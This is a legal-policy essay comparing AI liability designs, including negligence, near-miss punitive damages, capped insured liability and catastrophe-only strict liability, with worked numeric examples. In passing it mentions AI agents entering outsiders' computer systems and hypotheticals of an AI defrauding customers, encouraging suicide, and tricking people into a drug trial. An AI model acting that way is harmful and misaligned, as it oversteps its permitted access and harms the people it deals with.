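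The difficulty of defining care is a reason to doubt negligence rules, and Weil and Ball can both cite it. But it gives no particular support to a rule that spares careless developers from paying damages.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, opposes heavy regulation on similar grounds. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, favors "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns without sacrificing AI innovation." In another article, Londono warns that rigid rules could stifle AI before anyone fully understands its benefits. His colleague Solowey (2024), in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, objected to a bill that would have made AI providers liable for users' securities violations with little or no proof of what the providers knew or intended.

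These arguments weigh against new burdens but don't support a shield from liability, since a rule that Congress writes before it understands the technology can be too lenient as easily as too strict. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies the light-touch view consistently. He opposes most technology-specific statutes because he thinks the general law of torts, contracts and crimes can already handle new inventions. By that reasoning, Congress should neither exempt AI developers from ordinary negligence law nor impose strict liability on them.

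Ball's imaginary cross-examination does reveal a serious problem with relying on lawsuits. Every worrying test result may become evidence against the company that ran the test. Ramakrishnan expects this to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, which is dangerous when the public depends on them to discover those risks. A liability shield would ease developers' fear of creating such evidence, but it would also remove a reason to fix what the tests revealed. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation that would let the government or neutral experts check the developers' work.

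### Leaving it to contracts

Ball wants contracts to determine who pays for most AI accidents. In the second part of his series, he proposes that AI systems acting for the developer and the customer negotiate terms for each commercial use. The developer might promise a florist that it will cover millions of dollars in losses, while a hospital would have to carry more of the risk itself. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers would publish basic information about their models. In return for taking part, developers would be immune from tort suits.

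The history of dangerous jobs gives this idea some support, because wages rose with risk in several industries. Bargaining therefore achieved something even for workers with little power, and a hospital with its own lawyers is in a much better position to bargain than Farwell was. Contracts could also settle in advance who pays, whereas a lawsuit over an AI accident might take years and leave most victims with nothing.

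But judges threw out many such bargains because customers could not negotiate them, as with Chrysler's warranty in the *Henningsen* era. Ball acknowledges that people who buy software today can't negotiate its terms either. His AI negotiators might change that for businesses, but they would not help a business that could only choose between a few developers offering similar terms.

The bigger difficulty is that many accidents injure people who never signed a contract. Ball says the contracts could include money for third parties, but a developer and its customer have little reason to be generous to strangers who can't sue them. A reader raised much the same objection in a comment on the essay. Even if contracts are the best way for a developer and a customer to divide a loss, that doesn't explain why a bystander should bear it when the developer was careless. The bystander would also need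 a right to sue before she had anything to bargain with. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, tort law's duty of care does not come from a contract, and companies owe it to everyone they foreseeably put at risk.

Ball also doubts that his contracts could handle a catastrophe, such as a pandemic that a drug company starts by accident while using an AI scientist.

### The people outside the contract

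In 2026 AI agents entered computer systems that belonged to outsiders. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* names incidents involving the AI model host Hugging Face, the software distributor RubyGems, and an Australian government health portal. Like the farmer beside the railroad, people whose records are in a health portal can't demand a lower price or a higher wage in exchange for the risk. They haven't bought anything from the developer, and most will never have heard of the agent.

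These incidents are more like the escaped model, a scenario Ball called outlandish in 2025, than a customer's misuse, so a shield limited to misuse might not cover them. There are only a few such incidents, and most of the best-known suits against AI developers so far concern harm to users, so it is too early to say that strangers will be the main victims. But strangers have the least protection outside tort law, and even tort law protects them little if their losses are purely financial.

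Weil treats the risk to these people as a standard external cost, and the standard remedy is to make whoever creates it pay. Governments can do that with a tax when each unit of pollution does about the same harm, as with a ton of carbon dioxide. Nobody knows how much to tax a given AI model, but it should often be possible to trace an injury to a particular system afterward, so liability suits AI better than a tax does.

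Weil doesn't expect liability to solve everything. He thinks no one can sue over AI-generated election propaganda. If one company publishes a model that helps competitors catch up, and another company rushes out something dangerous in response, the victims can't hold the first company responsible. He also expects developers to spend too little on safety research that benefits all of them, so he would support it with prizes and public money.

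### A subsidy without a shield

A developer can leave part of its costs to others even if no statute protects it and courts hold it strictly liable. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is 0.1 percent of $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year. But the company is what lawyers call judgment-proof: it can't pay more than it is worth, so it can expect to pay only $100 million a year. The other $900 million falls on the victims, or on taxpayers if the government steps in.

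The shortfall also affects how much the company spends on safety. Suppose it could halve the risk for $300 million a year. This would save society $500 million but the company only $50 million, so the company has no financial reason to do it.

If the same safeguard cost $75 million, the company would still skip it under strict liability, because it would save only $50 million. A negligence rule might lead the company to install it. If a court would consider the company careless without the safeguard, the company can expect to pay $100 million a year if it leaves the safeguard out and nothing if it installs it, so it spends the $75 million. For accidents too large for the company to pay for, negligence can thus produce more care than strict liability, as long as courts know which safeguards to demand. That complicates Weil's case for strict liability, though the company would skip the $300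 million safeguard under either rule.

OpenAI might be unable to pay for a trillion-dollar accident despite its $1.25 trillion valuation, because much of that value is investors' hope of future profits, which could disappear after the accident. If OpenAI had only its $73 billion in cash and securities left, its expected payment in the example would be $73 million.

People who disagree about most of the subject agree that liability has a limited ability to deter extreme harms. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that tort law can't give a company a financial reason to prevent harm beyond what the company is worth. Weil says that a company facing certain bankruptcy has no reason to care how much worse the harm gets. Ball thinks managers tend to put such extreme risks aside, and that liability alone does little to change that.

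A liability shield would therefore matter less for the very worst accidents than its supporters and critics suggest. The expected harm from the trillion-dollar accident is $1 billion. If Congress capped the company's liability at $50 billion, its expected payment for that accident would fall from $100 million to $50 million. Low caps do the most damage when the company has the money to pay. If an accident did $60 billion of harm, which the company could otherwise pay for in full, victims would be left $10 billion short under a $50 billion cap and $59 billion short under a $1 billion cap.

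### Where the comparison with railroads breaks down

AI is spreading much faster than railroads did. The country needed decades to build its railroads, while ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in two months. Railroads had few accidents in their early years, but a young AI industry could do a great deal of harm in a year, which weakens the argument that a temporary shield would leave few victims uncompensated. Lawmakers would also have less time to correct a mistake than Massachusetts did, which took 45 years to limit the fellow-servant rule. But the benefits of AI may arrive quickly too, so the public could lose more from a rule that delayed a useful model by a year than from one that delayed a railroad.

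The worst AI accident could also be far larger than any train wreck. Hunt worried that a single spark might burn down a neighborhood, but a railroad could survive most of its accidents. Railroads in Iowa and Georgia kept laying track after those states let railroad workers sue over coworkers' carelessness. That is some evidence that AI developers could withstand ordinary claims, but it is little guide to how they would respond to the threat of a ruinous one. Similarly, the evidence that liability saved railroad workers' lives involves deaths that railroads could pay for, so it doesn't show that liability would prevent a disaster no company could pay for.

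Modern insurance weakens arguments on both sides. Companies can now buy liability insurance, so ordinary lawsuits are less likely to ruin them than Hunt feared. Many victims have health or property insurance, so a shield would not leave all of them as badly off as the Pittsburgh widows. But AI is harder to insure than an established business because insurers have little accident history to work from. Insurance also cannot replace liability, because a company that nobody can sue has little reason to buy liability insurance. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticized a draft report for California for suggesting that insurance alone would make AI companies bear their costs.

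Judges created most of the rules that spared the railroads, while AI developers would probably get their protection from a statute. The White House wants a single national standard for AI, according to The Fulcrum, so a liability shield might bind every state. It would then be less likely to weaken state by state, as the nineteenth-century rules did. But a statute has an advantage over an opinion like Shaw's, because legislators can attach conditions to it and voters can see what they are giving away. This answers Ball's objection to policy made by judges and much of Horwitz's objection to a subsidy that nobody notices.

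## What arrangements lie between full liability and a shield?

Like the nuclear and vaccine statutes, most detailed proposals for AI liability fall between strict liability for every harm and complete immunity. Some keep the ordinary negligence rule and close its gaps. Others replace it for the largest accidents, which a developer may be unable to pay for.

### Negligence with fewer gaps

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, would keep negligence as the main rule. Careless developers would owe damages with no cap. The public would get useful functions that developers might block under strict liability.

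He wants courts to extend the rule to some harms it seldom covers. If a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, or a chatbot that has sexual conversations with a child, the victim usually has no negligence claim because the harm is purely financial or emotional. Under his proposal, developers would have a duty to take care that their models don't do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. If an agent had hacked the payment company, the ten thousand shops that lost sales might then have a claim.

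He would also make carelessness easier to prove. If a model had plainly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a suicide, the jury could infer that the developer was careless without other evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had been careful. Plaintiffs may need this help because many of the outside experts who could testify once worked for frontier developers, may still own shares in them, or rely on them for access to models.

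Weil mainly objects that courts in negligence cases examine a developer's precautions but not its decision to release a dangerous model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts sometimes condemn such decisions. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a company is negligent if it sells a drug it should know is "too harmful to be used by anyone." This precedent only partly answers Weil's objection, because selling such a drug is easier to condemn than releasing a model that helps millions of people and has a small chance of causing a disaster.

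Negligence also has an advantage when an accident would bankrupt the developer. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a company worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programs.

| Program | Cost | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Company's expected loss if always liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
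| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society. Under strict liability, the company picks the basic program, which costs it $60 million in all. If courts treat the advanced program as reasonable care, the company can adopt it for $50 million and owe no damages, so a negligence rule produces more care than strict liability.

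Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive program too, but on these figures the incentive is too weak. Even with no safety program, the company expects to lose only $100 million from this accident, so it wouldn't spend $200 million to avoid liability. If a court insisted on the comprehensive program, the company would still adopt only the basic one.

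He warns that a developer facing a judgment it can't pay might take bigger risks to earn the money before the case ends. This is one reason he also wants regulation.

### Paying for near misses

Weil proposes strict liability plus a way to charge developers for the risk of catastrophes they could never pay for. When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the harm done plus punitive damages for the larger risk. Courts normally use punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, to punish outrageous conduct.

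Take the earlier company, worth $100 billion, whose 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion accident left $900 million of expected harm unpaid. Suppose the same flaw in its model also has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a near miss that does $200 million of harm. For the company to face the missing $900 million, the extra award *A* for each near miss must satisfy

*0.05 × A = $900 million, so A = $18 billion*

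The company had rejected a $300 million safeguard that would have halved the risk, because it saved only $50 million. If the safeguard also halves the chance of a near miss, it now saves another $450 million in expected punitive damages and $5 million in ordinary damages, so the company installs it.

Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the award among victims:

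*S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)*

*S* is one victim's share, *N* is the expected harm that would go unpaid, and *C<sub>P</sub>* is the victim's ordinary damages. *C<sub>T</sub>* is the total ordinary damages the developer should have expected to pay, here 5 percent of $200 million, or $10 million. A victim who lost $1 million would receive a tenth of $900 million, or $90 million. (The last fraction equals one if all the injuries are equally good signs of the larger danger.)

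However, the post is inconsistent about *C<sub>T</sub>*, which it also describes as the harm the system actually did. On that reading, the total award in the example would be only $900 million, and the company would expect to pay $45 million a year.

Weil's best-known example has a similar problem. In it, an AI system tricks and pressures 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so it adds $2 billion to the award, or $20 million for each participant. That amount is right only if a near miss was certain to happen. If the chance of a near miss was 5 percent, the added award would have to be $40 billion.

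A developer might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's 2024 summary of his proposal, raised this worry, and he agreed that it was a real problem. He addresses it with the last fraction in the formula. If precautions that halve a victim's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, *E<sub>P</sub>* is 1. If they cut that risk by only a tenth, *E<sub>P</sub>* is 0.2, and the victim's share is smaller. A developer would then gain less by preventing accidents that have little to do with catastrophe. But jurors would have to estimate this relationship, and nobody yet knows how to measure it.

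### Would anyone award or insure $18 billion?

A court today would almost certainly refuse to make such an award. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and Weil writes in his summary that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Courts could not relax these rules only for AI, so he thinks the change is more likely to come from legislation. Due process has also made courts reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the victims' losses. The $18 billion award is 90 times the harm, and the award in the drug trial is 200 times. A statute could drop the malice requirement but could not override the constitutional right to due process.

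In reply to doubts about the jury's estimate, Weil points out that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. Knowing this is less helpful than it sounds, because his post on the formula says experts should estimate the danger as it appeared when the developer made its decision, without adjusting the odds because an accident followed. Experts can use the failure to choose which dangers to study, but not to estimate how likely those dangers were.

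An insurer would have to charge this one company at least $900 million a year to cover the award. California and New York don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so a law that relied on insurance would need an exception in those states. Without insurance, the company could still pay the $18 billion award from its $100 billion in assets. But if the yearly chance of a near miss were below 0.9 percent, the award would have to exceed everything the company owns.

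Weil recognizes this limit. He calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten. The example has 50 near misses. If near misses turned out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as with new drugs.

The design would also deter a catastrophe much better than it would compensate the victims. The $18 billion goes to people hurt in the near miss, while victims of the trillion-dollar accident would still share at most $100 billion. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* discusses sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. A fund reserved for future victims would do more to cover their losses.

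### A cap with compulsory insurance

Trout's 2024 proposal would limit how much victims could claim but ensure that more of that amount could be paid. It covers only "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Lawmakers might define them by the size of the loss, the way the system failed, or the involvement of biological weapons or critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was at fault, and the developer would lose most of its usual defenses. It would be the only company victims could sue, so a start-up that had built a product on the model would owe nothing. The developer's liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance.

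Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims and not to prevent catastrophes. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody knows how to do that for arbitrarily capable AI systems, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Trout replies that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, and that a cap set well above those assets, with insurance behind it, would raise that limit. The proposal suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers less active without making them much more careful.

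Suppose the company worth $100 billion has to insure itself up to a $200 billion cap. It previously expected to pay $100 million a year for the trillion-dollar accident, but an accurate premium would be at least $200 million. If a $75 million safeguard halved the risk and the insurer halved the premium in response, the company would save $100 million, so it would buy the safeguard. Under strict liability without insurance, it would have skipped it. Victims would share $200 billion instead of $100 billion, still only a fifth of their losses. Trout's cap therefore improves on uninsured strict liability, but it leaves $800 million a year of expected harm that Weil's award is meant to address.

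The definition of a critical occurrence would cause disputes. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that the parties may disagree about what counts as an insurable "AI incident". Under Trout's rules, how an event was classified would determine whether victims had to prove fault, whom they could sue and whether the insurer paid.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another way to fund compensation, in which rival frontier developers cover the damages that one of them can't pay. Each rival's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from factors like its computing power and AI revenue. If an accident did $150 billion of harm and the responsible company could pay only $100 billion, a rival assigned 40 percent of the remainder would owe $20 billion. Nuclear reactor owners already share losses similarly. Careful developers could fairly complain about paying for a careless one, but they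 would also have a reason to watch each other.

### Can insurers act as regulators?

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents. It reduces harm only if the insurer's prices, inspections and conditions more than offset this effect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) concludes that insurers have the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers put less pressure on a company to prevent those.

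Nuclear power is the encouraging precedent. The insurers' pool sends engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the owners. The industry's own safety institute also inspects plants. According to Trout, after one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and federal regulators, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Inspecting AI models would be harder, because there is less agreement about what a safe model looks like.

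Critics point to insurers that underpriced policies to win business, or that helped policyholders avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. Trout therefore wants the law to encourage a single specialized insurer for a few large developers, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own. It would cover only catastrophes, and with no competitors, it could raise standards without losing customers. Developers could not satisfy the insurance requirement by setting up captive insurers, which insure only their owners. Trout thinks a broad requirement covering routine risks would work less well.

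Such an insurer is unlikely to appear without a legal requirement, because insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks of this kind. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which may have an interest in the argument but did not fund the research.

### Strict liability only for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model state bill from July 2026, would make frontier developers strictly liable when their models kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill does not cap liability or require insurance. Deployers and ordinary users would owe nothing under it, though other laws would still apply to them. Developers could not use contracts to shift the cost to their customers.

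This bill's thresholds are close to those in Illinois SB 3444, but crossing them would create liability instead of ending it. A careful developer could owe nothing for $900 million in property damage but the full amount for $1.1 billion. The bill adds up deaths from all of a developer's models over twelve months, so it might apply to many separate suicides as well as to a single disaster.

The bill applies strict liability to the accidents a developer may be unable to pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, it might avoid liability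 by choosing the safer one.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the developer holds the evidence. That is a good reason to make proof easier, but Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would also do that. The bill also lets victims collect the whole amount from any frontier developer that contributed to the model, which makes more money available. Weil doubts that this kind of joint liability would help much. In a discussion of his summary, he wrote that it would raise the largest harm that could be compensated by less than a factor of ten. Adding compulsory insurance to the bill would help more.

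Another objection, made by Geistfeld (2026) in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, is that strict liability can hurt the people it protects if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than it improves their safety. This objection is most persuasive for customers, who may pay for the developer's insurance through higher prices. It is less persuasive for strangers, who never buy the product and so don't pay those prices.

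The bill has a special rule for developers that publish their model weights, the numbers that let anyone run a model. They would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes during the next five years. But victims would still have to prove which model the attacker used, which is harder when the developer has no record of its use. Ramakrishnan fears that strict liability could therefore encourage developers to release models in this riskier way.

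### Protection that a developer earns

The value of a safe harbor like the RISE Act's depends on whether anyone checks that developers meet its conditions. Requiring an audit would be a stronger condition than requiring disclosure, but an audit could miss a fault, and the victims would then bear the loss. Ramakrishnan instead suggests making a developer that wrongfully harms someone pay extra damages if it had not hired competent, independent auditors. Suppose a careless developer does $100 million of harm. Under a safe harbor, it pays nothing if it had an audit and $100 million if it didn't. If the law instead doubled damages for developers without an audit, the developer would pay $100 million with an audit and $200 million without one. The audit saves the developer $100 million under either rule, but only the second rule compensates the victims in both cases. Independent auditors are hard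 to find, however, because many experts have ties to the developers.

The draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would exchange transparency duties for a temporary limit on state rules. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over three years would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks. Those with 25 million monthly American users would have to publish how they intend their models to behave if minors might use them. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both duties. For three years, states could not impose new rules on how developers build and release models in the areas of pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health.

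The draft gives developers no immunity from tort suits. Courts would have to consider how a developer distributed its model and who had control when the harm occurred, but the draft creates no new defense and does not change the burden of proof. Developers also do not have to earn the pause in state rules individually, so a company that ignored its disclosure duties would risk a penalty but still benefit from the pause.

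Weil (2025) warned in *The Case for AI Liability* that the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules would leave "a regulatory vacuum". The criticism is weaker against Ball's draft, which would pause state rules for three years, cover fewer subjects and preserve general tort law. The draft could still block a state from requiring safer training for chatbots that discuss suicide. The pause would end automatically, but Congress could renew it, as it has repeatedly renewed the Price-Anderson Act.

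### Four tests from earlier industries

The older industries suggest four tests for these designs: whether they pay victims reliably, whether they make the work safer, whether anyone can see their cost, and when any privilege they grant ends. Workers' compensation shows the value of paying reliably, but the coal mines show that a rule can pay victims and still fail to make the work safer. Horwitz's argument about hidden subsidies is a reason to ask about cost, and Price-Anderson's long life is a reason to ask when the privilege ends.

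| Design | Are victims paid? | Is care rewarded? | Is the cost visible? | Does the privilege expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan's negligence rule | If the developer was careless and can pay | Yes, where courts know what to demand | Partly; losses without fault stay with victims | No special privilege |
| Weil's near-miss damages | Yes in near misses; only partly in a catastrophe | Yes, if near misses are common enough | Yes, if juries can estimate the risk | No special privilege |
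| Trout's capped liability | Yes, up to the cap | Yes, if the insurer prices and inspects well | Yes in premiums, but not above the cap | No end date for the cap |
| Shared liability among rivals | Yes, up to what the rivals can pay | Partly, through each company's share | Mostly after an accident | No special privilege |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Yes above the threshold, if the developer can pay | Yes, but weakly for ruinous accidents | Mostly after an accident | No special privilege |
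| RISE Act safe harbor | Often not by the developer | Disclosure is; careful design much less | No, lost claims appear in no budget | Only if disclosure stops |
| Extra damages without an audit | If the developer is liable and can pay | Yes, along with auditing | Partly, through audits and judgments | No special privilege |
| Ball's draft | As under existing tort law | As under existing tort law | Risk plans are public, but costs are not | Yes, after three years |
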